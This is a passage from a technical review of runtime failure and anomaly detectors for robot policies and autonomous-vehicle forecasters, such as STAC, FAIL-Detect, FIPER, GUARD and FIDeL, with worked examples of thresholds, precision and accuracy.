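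The familiarity score and the simulator score each make up for a weakness of the other. If a network hardly responds to its input, every real image would register as familiar, but the network would fail to lift the cube even in the simulator. A policy that excels in the simulator may depend on details that real images lack, and its familiarity score can reveal this.

To check the ranking, Leibovich and colleagues ran every policy 49 times on a real arm, with the cube in a different position each time. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged about 30%. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings from two rounds of real tests had a correlation of 0.97, which the researchers treat as the ceiling for any method.

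The combined score agreed with the real ranking better than either of its parts in almost every comparison. Leibovich and colleagues give these correlations only as plots, so the exact gain is hard to determine. Familiarity alone was less reliable and depended heavily on how they set up the detector. The combined score also beat off-policy classification, an existing method that uses successful and failed real attempts. That method used 2,940 attempts, all from the policies it was ranking, whereas the combined score used 100 real images from a scripted arm. Even 64 images of the scene before the arm moved gave similar results.

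Ranking policies is much easier than finding their errors, partly because scores can be averaged over many images. Suppose the better of two policies has a familiarity score that is higher by 0.3 on average, but the scores for single images vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent, comparing one image from each policy ranks the two correctly only 58% of the time, while comparing the averages of 100 images from each does so 98% of the time. An alarm about a particular state has to be based on that state and perhaps the few before it, which leaves little to average.

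A ranking also needs no threshold, so false alarms and the base error rate don't affect it. The policies differed widely, and the correlation improved when the researchers removed some that were nearly alike. The difference between states that a single policy handles well and badly may be much smaller than the difference between a policy that never succeeds and one that succeeds 92% of the time.

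Finally, the real images came from the scripted arm, which solves the task, so they may not include the states that a failing policy reaches. The best policy lifted the cube from about 45 of the 49 positions. An engineer could use the ranking to choose this policy to try first, but not to identify the four or so positions where it fails.

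## Unusual observations and inconsistent actions as failure signals in robot arms

Researchers have tested whether detectors can predict which runs of a chosen policy will fail on robot arms, which a ranking of policies does not show. They label each run by whether the robot completed the task, so a failure label does not necessarily mean that the policy made an error. The test runs include successes under unfamiliar conditions, so the results show whether a detector responds to failure or only to novelty.

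Nearly all of these policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The results are still relevant to trained policies in general, because the detectors use only a policy's observations, internal features and actions, which any trained network has. The two kinds of training can also overlap. For example, in *GUARD*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot hand to imitate a reinforcement learning agent.

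Some results from imitation learning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A policy trained by imitation has usually seen only good runs, so one mistake can take it into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. A reinforcement learning policy makes many mistakes in training and learns from them, so unfamiliar states may be less closely tied to failure. Detectors that compare successive plans suit the many imitation policies that plan a sequence of actions at once, but would not work on the many reinforcement learning policies that choose one action at a time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

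Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced the predecessor of these detectors, SelfOracle, in 2019 to monitor simulated cars. It uses autoencoders trained on images from normal driving. When the reconstruction error rises, it warns that the car may soon crash or leave the road. It predicted 77% of these events, up to six seconds in advance.

### Comparing each plan with the one before

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combine two detectors in a monitor called Sentinel. They apply it to diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions. Different random numbers can lead to different sequences, so in the same situation the policy may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next.

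The first detector, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. In one task, the policy plans 16 actions, carries out the first four, then receives a new observation and plans another 16. The last 12 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. These should agree if events went as the old plan assumed, but will probably differ if, for example, the plan assumed a lid would move and it stayed put.

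Comparing just two plans would cause false alarms, because the policy might choose left the first time and right the second by chance. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time, 32 in this task and 256 in tasks with more alternatives, and compares the batches. With a and a′ as plans from the old batch and b and b′ as plans from the new one, all cut to the overlapping actions, one version of the distance is

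D = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b)

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β). The similarity k is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and β sets how quickly it falls. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, D is about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If both batches are split evenly between left and right, all three averages are about 0.5, so D is about 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The policy is undecided in the second case, but it is consistently undecided, and STAC raises no alarm.

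STAC adds up the distance D over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. In the simulated tasks, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful runs under familiar conditions. Adding up the distances makes slight but persistent jitter detectable. Unlike CUSUM, STAC does not subtract an allowance for normal variation, so the total grows in every run and tends to be higher in longer ones.

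### Closing a box of an unfamiliar size

In the Close Box experiment, two simulated mobile arms fold in the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs under familiar conditions. When Agia and colleagues changed the size and proportions of the box beyond those in the demonstrations, the success rate fell to 41%.

The researchers compared STAC with detectors that use a network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score the image by its distance from the embeddings of successful runs. They tried the policy's own image encoder and two networks trained on other pictures, CLIP and ResNet. They added up the scores over each run and set the thresholds as they did for STAC.

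The true-positive rate (TPR) here is the share of failed runs with an alarm, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful runs without one.

| Detector | TPR, familiar | TNR, familiar | TPR, unfamiliar | TNR, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance, policy's encoder | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance, CLIP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
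| Distance, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On unfamiliar boxes, all three distance detectors flagged every run. Their precision was therefore 59%, the share of runs that failed. STAC's precision was about 95%.

The distance detectors flagged the successful runs because a box of a new size looks different in every image, whether or not the arms can close it. In the failed runs, the detector that used the policy's own encoder raised an alarm after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC. Unlike a green floor, a new box size matters to the task because the arms have to move differently. But the policy often adjusted correctly, and the distance between images cannot show whether it did.

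Combining the results for familiar and unfamiliar boxes hides this problem. Across all runs, the CLIP detector had a true negative rate of 0.68 and an accuracy of 79%, because most of the successes came from familiar boxes, on which it worked well.

The policy's own encoder also missed three quarters of the failures on familiar boxes. One possible reason is that even small, seemingly indistinguishable changes can take a policy outside the region where its training makes it reliable, as Sentinel's first author, Christopher Agia, warns in his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

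Embedding distance did well in PushT, a task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block into position, although only STAC achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) above 90%. Agia and colleagues explain that unfamiliarity happened to coincide with failure in this task. How well such a detector predicts failure therefore depends on how many of the unfamiliar situations the policy can handle, which engineers seldom know in advance.

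STAC has a different weakness. It can miss failures in which the policy consistently carries out a wrong plan, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them. Sentinel's second detector is a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images and text. It receives a video of the run, a description of the task and the time elapsed, and judges whether the robot will finish in time. With both detectors, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, with a reported 7% increase in the false-positive rate. The language model GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it can detect a stalled robot but is too slow to prevent a collision.

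Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. They had only ten other successful runs to set STAC's threshold. Even setting it at the highest total score from those ten runs guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%, so ten runs are too few to guarantee 5%.

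### A threshold that changes during the run

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents FAIL-Detect, which works with many different scores. The most successful one, logpZO, uses only observations. A network learns to move the features of normal observations gradually until they form a standard bell-shaped cloud around zero. A new observation goes through the same movement and ends at a point Z. Its score is

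‖Z‖²

the squared distance from the centre of the cloud. If the network could only shift, rotate and stretch the data, this score would be the squared Mahalanobis distance. But it can also bend the data, so it can fit normal observations that form a curve or several clusters.

FAIL-Detect compares this score with a threshold that varies over the run. A score that is normal while a gripper closes around an object may be alarming while the arm moves through empty space, and a constant threshold has to allow for both. Functional conformal prediction, an extension of the whole-run thresholds described earlier, can set a separate value for each moment. A typical version has five steps:

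1. Record successful runs and divide them into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the average score μₜ at each time t and the usual deviation from it, sₜ.
3. For each run in the second group, find the highest value that (score − μₜ) / sₜ reaches at any time.
4. Choose a number k that exceeds the desired share of these maxima, such as 95%, with a small correction for the limited number of runs.
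5. Set the threshold at time t to μₜ + k sₜ.

Suppose the score averages 10 with a usual deviation of 2 while the gripper closes, and 4 with a deviation of 0.5 while the arm moves freely. If k is 3, the thresholds are 16 and 5.5. A score of 8 then raises an alarm during free movement but not during the grasp.

Because each run in the second group contributes its maximum, the 5% limit on false alarms still covers a whole successful run, if it comes from the same source as the calibration runs. The limit does not apply to failed runs. A score made of random numbers would also satisfy it and catch only about 5% of the failures.

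The researchers tested thresholds from familiar runs on a real robot under changed conditions. The robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and to wipe up a spill with a green towel. Most of the scores performed worse than before, and in some cases nearly every successful run triggered an alarm. Because the crumpled towel and the spatula were introduced together, the experiment can't separate the effect of a harder task from that of an irrelevant object.

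The researchers set a second group of thresholds using successful runs in the new conditions. An engineer would have to collect these runs first, as when refitting the warehouse detector. The original thresholds worked well enough in simulation, where the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres during the run.

According to *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, many of the successful real-robot runs that the detector flagged were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. If so, some of the alarms counted as false were correct. But relabelling runs after seeing the alarms would favour the detector, so it would be better to define poor execution beforehand, for example with a time limit.

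Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. In the simulated tasks, logpZO ranked among the top three scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, and STAC did so in nine.

Nearly all of STAC's alarms came after an average successful run would have ended. STAC was also slow, taking 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible, but they needed only 32 plans in some of their tasks.

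logpZO often raised alarms at recognisable moments, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper. These alarms help identify what went wrong, but one raised as the part slips detects the failure instead of predicting it. The researchers also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

### Requiring two warnings

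An unfamiliar observation can be harmless, and a policy's actions can be briefly uncertain in a successful run. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raises an alarm only if both recent observations are unfamiliar and recent actions are uncertain.

FIPER uses random network distillation, the method behind the Breakout detector, to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The score is a trained network's error in reproducing the output of a fixed random network. FIPER trains the first network on successful runs and gives both networks features from the policy's image encoder instead of the raw image. As with the latent version of Deep SVDD in CoinRun, this prevents alarms about details the encoder discards, but it can also make the detector miss important ones.

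The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. FIPER samples a batch of plans and sorts the actions for each future time step into bins. It then computes the entropy of the bins for each step and adds up the entropies across the plan.

Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty better than variance when there are several good options. Suppose five of ten sampled actions steer hard left (−1) and five steer hard right (+1). The variance is 1, while the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, because the actions fill only two bins. If the ten actions are spread evenly between −1 and +1, with one in each of ten bins, the variance falls to 0.41 but the entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30. The policy is less certain in the second case because its actions don't cluster around a few options, and only the entropy reflects this.

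FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone with the same threshold.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the complete method and of each score on its own:

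| Task | Observations only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, ahead of logpZO at 0.69 and STAC at 0.68. But most of its advantage over the action score alone came from one task, chair pushing. That task used recordings from the Sentinel study, which had evaluated its own monitor on only 20 runs. Adding the observation score raised accuracy by at most 0.03 in the other four tasks. In these experiments, then, uncertain actions predicted failure better than unfamiliar observations did.

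For the failures it caught, FIPER raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum run length on average, later than the action score (25%) and the observation score (18%), because it waits for two warnings.

The choice of rule and threshold had a large effect:

| Alarm when | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Alarm time, share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal, changing over time | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
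| Both scores are high | Percentile at each step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Conformal, changing over time | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Either score is high | Percentile at each step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

FIPER's main results use the threshold in the second row, which has no guarantee for whole runs. At each step, this threshold is a chosen percentile of the successful runs' scores at that step. With the 95th percentile and 20 independent steps, 64% of successful runs would exceed the threshold at least once.

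This threshold raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. If one run in ten fails, its precision is about 22%, compared with about 33% for the conformal threshold. Both thresholds have a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but the conformal one catches fewer failures and catches them later. Its false-alarm rate is 16%, above the researchers' target of 1% to 10%. This is not surprising, because the tests included unfamiliar successful runs, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

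They also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results across the test tasks. An engineer who had to choose these settings beforehand might not do as well.

The researchers also compared the scores of unfamiliar successes with those of familiar failures, a more direct test of whether novelty or failure causes the alarms. A pure novelty detector would give higher scores to the unfamiliar successes. Both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher on average for the familiar failures, so they respond to more than the change in conditions. Many individual runs can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold, as the observation score's balanced accuracy of 0.67 shows.

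### Long runs and early alarms

In the FIPER experiments, STAC's balanced accuracy on the PushT recordings from the Sentinel study was only 0.71, although Agia and colleagues had reported more than 0.90. One likely reason is the length of the runs. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one may continue until time runs out, so a score that adds up over the whole run tends to be higher for failures even if the policy behaves no more erratically. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports that adding up scores this way can improve accuracy but delays the alarm considerably, and attributes the improvement mainly to the greater length of failed runs.

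Episode length doesn't fully explain STAC's success at detecting failures in the box-closing task. On familiar boxes, STAC detected failures after 7.2 seconds on average, while the three distance scores, which also accumulated over time, took about 16 to 18 seconds. STAC took 14.7 seconds on unfamiliar boxes, where length may have contributed more. A comparison with a detector that only measures elapsed time would be useful, as it was for the injected faults.

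An alarm can also come too early to mean anything. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed and fails if the object falls off. They replayed each failed run and used a binary search over stopping times to find the last time step at which an emergency stop would still have saved the object.

They then tested ten versions of FAIL-Detect, which combined five scores with two types of policy. Every version flagged every run, successful or not. Slightly under 40% of the simulated runs failed, so precision in simulation was also slightly under 40%. The alarms came only 8% to 27% of the way from the start of a run to the last moment when stopping the arm could still save the object. If that moment came at 0.8 seconds, the alarm would come between 0.06 and 0.22 seconds.

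These alarms score very well on the usual measures of recall and detection time, and all of them came early enough to prevent the fall. However, they gave no indication of which objects would fall, and an operator who stopped the robot at each alarm would end every delivery shortly after it began.

More successful runs triggered alarms than the false-alarm guarantee should allow if the thresholds came from successful runs like those in the test. Either the calibration runs differed from the test runs or the FAIL-Detect versions were badly set up, so the experiment is weak evidence against the method in general.

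The camera and joint-sensor data did contain signs of the coming falls. A network that Shangguan and colleagues trained on the same kind of data had a precision of at least 0.97 in simulation and raised its alarms 92% to 96% of the way to the last moment when stopping was still useful. The network learned from labelled failures, so it is not an anomaly detector. Much of its success came from tracking the object's motion relative to the tray. Without this information, the precision of one version fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

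### Steering away from unusual states

All of these experiments measure whether anomalies and failures occur together. Gupta and colleagues instead tested whether a robot succeeds more often when it is made to avoid anomalous states. They used GUARD, a method that steers a trained policy without changing its network.

GUARD uses logpZO as its anomaly score U. After each action, the robot receives a reward that depends on how unfamiliar the next state s′ is:

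r = −(log U(s′) − m) / d

where m and d are the average and standard deviation of log U in runs of the original policy. A state one standard deviation more anomalous than average therefore earns −1. GUARD adds a standardised reward for completing the task and trains five networks to estimate the Q-value of each action from the total. This Q-value assumes that the robot continues with its own steered policy. An action that leads to trouble a second later can therefore get a low value even if the next state looks normal.

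The original policy produces an action by refining random numbers in steps. At each step, GUARD shifts the action slightly in the direction that increases the estimated Q-value. GUARD uses a lower estimate where the five networks disagree.

Gupta and colleagues tested four tasks with a simulated hand: moving a ball, turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door. They then added random noise to the actions to create a distribution shift. The results are averages over the four tasks:

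| Steering | Success, normal | Success, noisy | Anomaly, normal | Anomaly, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 41% | 38.5 | 45.4 |
| Lower anomaly directly, no Q-value | 72% | 52% | 11.1 | 32.7 |
| Q-value from task reward only | 66% | 50% | 25.3 | 52.3 |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% | 3.2 | 21.7 |

Lowering anomaly raised success on average. The clearest evidence is in the second row, where the method used only the anomaly of states and actions, without a task reward. Success rose from 60% to 72% under normal conditions and from 41% to 52% with noise. Adding the anomaly reward to the task reward had a much larger effect, raising success from 66% to 96% and from 50% to 80%.

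Part of GUARD's gain may come from more frequent feedback. The task reward changes only when the robot succeeds, whereas the anomaly reward gives feedback after every action, which makes learning easier. Gupta and colleagues also replaced logpZO with the error of a network that predicts the next state, which they consider a poor measure of unfamiliarity. The success rate at opening the door was then 61%, compared with 95% with logpZO and 21% with the task reward alone. A control with frequent rewards unrelated to anomaly would help separate the effect of feedback frequency from that of the anomaly signal.

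The anomaly scores come from a separate random-network-distillation detector and include only successful runs, so they don't show how anomalous the failed runs were. When the task was moving the ball with noisy actions, GUARD raised success from 45% to 79%, but the anomaly score also rose from 25 to 62, with a large margin of error. The score may have risen because the original policy succeeded only in easy runs that stayed close to the demonstrations, while GUARD also succeeded in runs that the noise had pushed into unusual states. If so, GUARD improved success by coping with unusual states as well as avoiding them.

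Reducing the policy's uncertainty did not help in the same way. Gupta and colleagues tested UA-Flow, which steers the policy towards actions it is more certain about, and success stayed at about 60% under normal conditions and 40% with noise. Uncertain actions were the better predictor of failure in the FIPER experiments, but uncertainty may be a symptom of the policy's problems more than a cause, although this evidence comes from only one method on four tasks.

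The researchers also trained GUARD in simulation for a real hand that handles a screwdriver, and tested it without further training. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts:

| Task | Original policy | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the screwdriver rotating | 20% | 60% |
| Turn it upright, palm down | 70% | 95% |
| Turn it upright, palm up | 30% | 10% |

Only the improvement in the first task is clearly too large to be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop in the last task, a difference of four successes, to the simulator, which modelled the contact between fingers and screwdriver inaccurately. On the real hand, the screwdriver often rotated during the movement, which had rarely happened in simulation. GUARD therefore had little data on this rotation and did not steer the hand to avoid it.

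## Separating harmless anomalies from those that end in failure

Some researchers accept that many anomalies are harmless, so they supplement the anomaly score with a judgment of whether the anomaly is likely to lead to failure. That judgment requires information that nominal data don't contain, such as records of past failures, a description of the task, or a way to predict what will happen next.

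### Unfamiliar starts and failed runs

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) scored the same robot runs for unfamiliarity and for risk of failure. Their policy is OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. This is a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movement. OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In simulation, it had up to 220 actions to complete each task, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

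The researchers created 1,400 unfamiliar starting situations, 200 for each of seven types of change: background, camera, wording of the instruction, lighting, image noise, layout of the objects, and starting position of the robot. The policy failed in 649 of these runs, or 46%. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes. In each of the ten tasks, the policy succeeded in some runs and failed in others under every type of change, so the task and the type of change don't determine the outcome.

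The unfamiliarity score uses only the first image and the instruction, so it is available before the robot moves. It distinguished altered starts from 500 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Zhu and colleagues trained it on both altered and ordinary starts, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. A detector that measured only the distance to the most similar ordinary start reached 0.818.

At its threshold, the trained classifier flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 altered starts. Of the 216 it did not flag, 45 ended in failure. These counts are enough to work out how well unfamiliarity predicted failure:

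| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 604 | 580 | 1,184 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 171 | 216 |
| Total | 649 | 751 | 1,400 |

The classifier flagged 93% of the failed runs, but also 77% of the successful ones. Its precision was 51%, only slightly above the 46% expected from random flagging. Alarms can therefore be poor predictors of failure even when the AUROC for unfamiliarity is 0.945.

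Flagged runs failed more often than the others (51% versus 21%), partly because the changes that were easiest to detect were also the most harmful. The classifier flagged every camera change but only 61% of the layout changes. The table leaves out runs from ordinary starts, for which the paper gives no outcomes. If OpenVLA seldom fails on those, unfamiliarity would predict failure better across all runs than among the altered ones alone.

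### What sixty steps of evidence add

To estimate the risk of failure, Zhu and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₃x₅₃)))

Seven of the 53 inputs encode the predicted type of change. Another 14 describe the robot's commands so far, including the size of its movements, how abruptly they change, and how often the gripper opens or closes. The last 32 summarise the policy's latent representation, averaged from step 10 onwards. The researchers fitted the weights to runs labelled as successes or failures, and always tested on a task left out of the fitting.

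The table gives the results when the alarm threshold is a risk of 50%. Precision follows from the other figures.

| Step | AUROC | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 | 60% | 36% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.768 | 58% | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 0.850 | 71% | 13% | 83% |

A version that used only the predicted type of change had an AUROC of 0.674, so observing the robot up to step 10 had added almost nothing to that prediction. Most of the useful evidence came from how the policy behaved over the next fifty steps.

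These figures describe the score at a single moment, but an operator may have to respond to the first alarm. By step 60, the risk had reached 50% at least once in 542 of the 649 failures and 381 of the 751 successes, so the precision of an alarm at that threshold is about 59%. Even a predictor trained on failures had raised an alarm in about half of the successful runs, usually because the risk rose briefly and fell again.

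Responding to the first alarm would interrupt 381 good runs and miss 107 failures. Using only the score at step 60 would interrupt 94 good runs and miss 190 failures. If one run in ten failed instead of nearly half, and the other rates stayed the same, precision would be about 15% for the first rule and 39% for the second.

Whether the alarm can wait depends on the failure. Waiting sixty steps does little harm if the gripper has merely missed the bowl, but it is too long if the gripper has dropped a glass. Zhu and colleagues count a run as failed when the robot uses up its 220 actions, and they don't mark when success became impossible.

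Waiting much longer also makes the prediction trivial. At step 160, only 25 of the eventual successes were still running, so 96% of the unfinished runs later failed, and elapsed time alone would have been enough to predict failure.

### Asking a vision-language model about the anomaly

Zhu and colleagues needed hundreds of failed runs to fit their predictor. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) avoids this by fitting an anomaly detector to normal demonstrations and asking a vision-language model whether each anomaly matters. Its method, FIDeL, is for policies trained by imitation and has four steps.

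A network divides every demonstration image into patches and describes each patch with a list of features. FIDeL's memory stores each feature's average and standard deviation across at most a few dozen demonstrations, separately for every patch and time step. FIDeL reserves half of the demonstrations for the thresholds.

**Matching.** FIDeL compares a new image with the memory of every time step. The cost c(p, q) of matching new patch p with remembered patch q is the distance between their features, in standard deviations. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets, then gives the total cost for time step t:

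Wₜ = the smallest possible sum of γ(p, q) c(p, q)

Here γ(p, q) is the share of the image that the method matches from p to q, and every patch must be fully matched. The anomaly score is the lowest Wₜ over all time steps.

Suppose the contents of two patches in an image have swapped places. Each patch is at distance 5 from the patch in the same position in memory, but at distance 1 from the patch in the other position. Optimal transport uses the crosswise match, so the score is 1 instead of 5. An object slightly to the left therefore raises the score less than it would in a position-by-position comparison, and an image from a slow robot can still match an earlier moment of the demonstration.

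FIDeL extends FAIL-Detect's time-varying conformal thresholds by giving each image patch its own threshold. It flags an image when more than a user-chosen percentage of its patches exceed their thresholds.

Only flagged images go to the vision-language model, Qwen 2.5. It receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a heatmap of the most unusual patches. It has to name the anomaly and classify it as harmless or a failure. Sentinel's vision-language model runs alongside the other detector and assesses task progress instead of reviewing that detector's alarms.

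Rolland and colleagues labelled anomalies and failures separately, which few of the earlier experiments did. In one task, a policy trained by imitation soldered with a real robot arm. Stray screws on the work surface counted as a harmless anomaly, and a dropped soldering iron counted as a failure. In the ten tasks of their other dataset, BotFails, people controlled an arm remotely, so those results concern visible failures rather than a policy's errors.

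When the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images that the unfiltered detector left unflagged fell by 23%. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the failure images but also 25.2% of the others. At these rates, if one image in ten showed a failure, about 27% of the flagged images would be failures.

A filter for harmless anomalies can only remove alarms, so it never finds a failure that the anomaly detector missed. It raises precision only if it discards a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones. Suppose the detector raises 100 correct alarms and 300 false ones, for a precision of 25%. Discarding 10 correct and 180 false alarms raises precision to 43%. Discarding half of each leaves precision at 25% and loses half of the detected failures.

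FIDeL's filter discards some real failures. Rolland and colleagues show this in one of their 20 soldering runs, where they describe the new misses as few but give no count, so it is hard to judge how much recall fell as precision rose.

Other failures never reach the filter. If a robot presses buttons in the wrong order, each image may still match some moment of a correct demonstration. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that the flexible matching used to prevent alarms about slow runs also hides this mistake.

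### Keeping only what helps predict the action

FIDeL reviews an anomaly after detecting it. One can also try to keep harmless anomalies out of the score from the start. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, do this for robots that navigate by camera, again with policies trained by imitation. They retrain the policy so that its latent representation z keeps little about the image o except what helps predict the demonstrator's action a. The training objective to maximise is

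average of log p(a | z) − β × KL

The first term rewards correct predictions of the action. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the latent representation is from pure noise, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises this. For each image, the network outputs an average μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every latent number, which gives

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A latent number that carries no information about the image has μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 and adds 0 to the KL divergence. One with μᵢ = 3 and σᵢ = 1 adds 4.5. After training, the KL divergence is used as the anomaly score, with a conformal threshold computed from normal runs.

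Floor colour doesn't help predict how the demonstrator steers, so training doesn't reward the network for encoding it. This should reduce false alarms from repainted floors, but the objective doesn't guarantee it, because a colour absent from the demonstrations may still affect the latent numbers. The network may also discard something that matters only in deployment, as in CoinRun.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 180 ten-second recordings, half of them normal. In the other half, they staged a hazard after eight seconds: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path, or an obstacle that suddenly appeared nearby. Half of the recordings came from new kinds of places, so the normal ones included some harmless novelty. The better of two InFeR versions beat all the alternatives, including random network distillation and autoencoders. However, the test counted every staged hazard as a positive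 without checking whether the policy would have failed.

The experiment also gives only weak evidence that learning from actions made the alarms more relevant. Wang and colleagues report that detectors that learned from images alone performed comparably at detection. Learning from actions helped more clearly with locating the cause. In front of a closed door, InFeR's heatmap highlighted the door, while an image-only network's heatmap highlighted the texture of the floor.

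The heatmap guides the recovery. If the unusual region is on the right, the robot turns left, and if it is straight ahead, the robot retraces its steps. After too many failed attempts, it asks for help. On a real four-legged robot, the researchers compared this with a version that received the same kind of alarm but chose its response at random. Each row covers 20 trials for each version:

| Hazard | Detected by each version | Handled using the heatmap | Handled with random responses |
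|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way out | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Obstacle suddenly nearby | 18 | 17 | 11 |

In the last three rows, the robot handled 51 of 60 hazards with the heatmap and 37 of 60 without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Information about what caused the alarm therefore helped beyond the alarm itself. Every trial contained a hazard, so the trials don't measure false alarms, but Wang and colleagues report that chairs and tables sometimes triggered the detector too early. Retraining may also have weakened the policy somewhat. Its success rate stayed at 90% in one ordinary navigation task but fell from 90% to 80% in another.

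### Wrong forecasts that don't raise the cost

Engineers can calculate the consequences of an anomaly directly when they can define what counts as a bad outcome. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies this to self-driving cars. The monitored system is a network that forecasts the movements of other road users, not a reinforcement learning policy. Another program uses the forecasts to plan the car's path.

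Suppose the network predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If that car turns away from the self-driving car instead, the forecast is wrong but the danger decreases. An equally large error could cause a crash if the neighbouring car turns into the self-driving car's path, so only this second error should raise an alarm.

The detector draws M possible futures from the forecast and calculates the cost of the planned path in each. The cost includes terms such as the time to a collision and the distance to other road users. Once the other cars have moved, the detector calculates the real cost c* and raises an alarm if

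c* ≥ at least M − n of the M predicted costs

where n sets the sensitivity. A harmful forecasting error here means that the real cost lies in the top share p of the predicted distribution. If it does not, the probability of a false alarm is at most the probability that n or fewer of M random draws fall in that top share. With p = 5%, M = 59 and n = 0, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

The limit on missed errors is one minus the limit on false alarms, or about 95% in this example. Engineers can choose settings that guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but the theory never guarantees both.

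For the main test, people looked at plots of 2,568 simulated traffic situations and labelled the forecasting errors that mattered, without seeing the costs. Only 3.5% of the situations contained one. The table gives each detector's results at its best threshold, with the precision that follows from them:

| What triggers the alarm | AUROC | Errors missed | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
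| A higher cost than predicted | 0.946 | 7.9% | 8.4% | 28% |
| A short time to collision | 0.864 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 15% |
| A movement the forecast considered unlikely | 0.693 | 24.5% | 45.9% | 6% |

The last row is close to ordinary anomaly detection, and its precision is barely above the 3.5% base rate. Calculating the cost makes the alarms about five times as precise. Even the simple time-to-collision rule does much better than unlikelihood, which suggests a rough measure of consequences is more useful here than a measure of surprise.

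Farid and colleagues also ran the detectors on recordings of human drivers that contained no collisions. The unlikelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the situations, while the cost-based detector flagged 5% to 6%. Some of these alarms marked events worth studying, such as a pedestrian who moved quickly towards the car after the network had predicted they would stand still.

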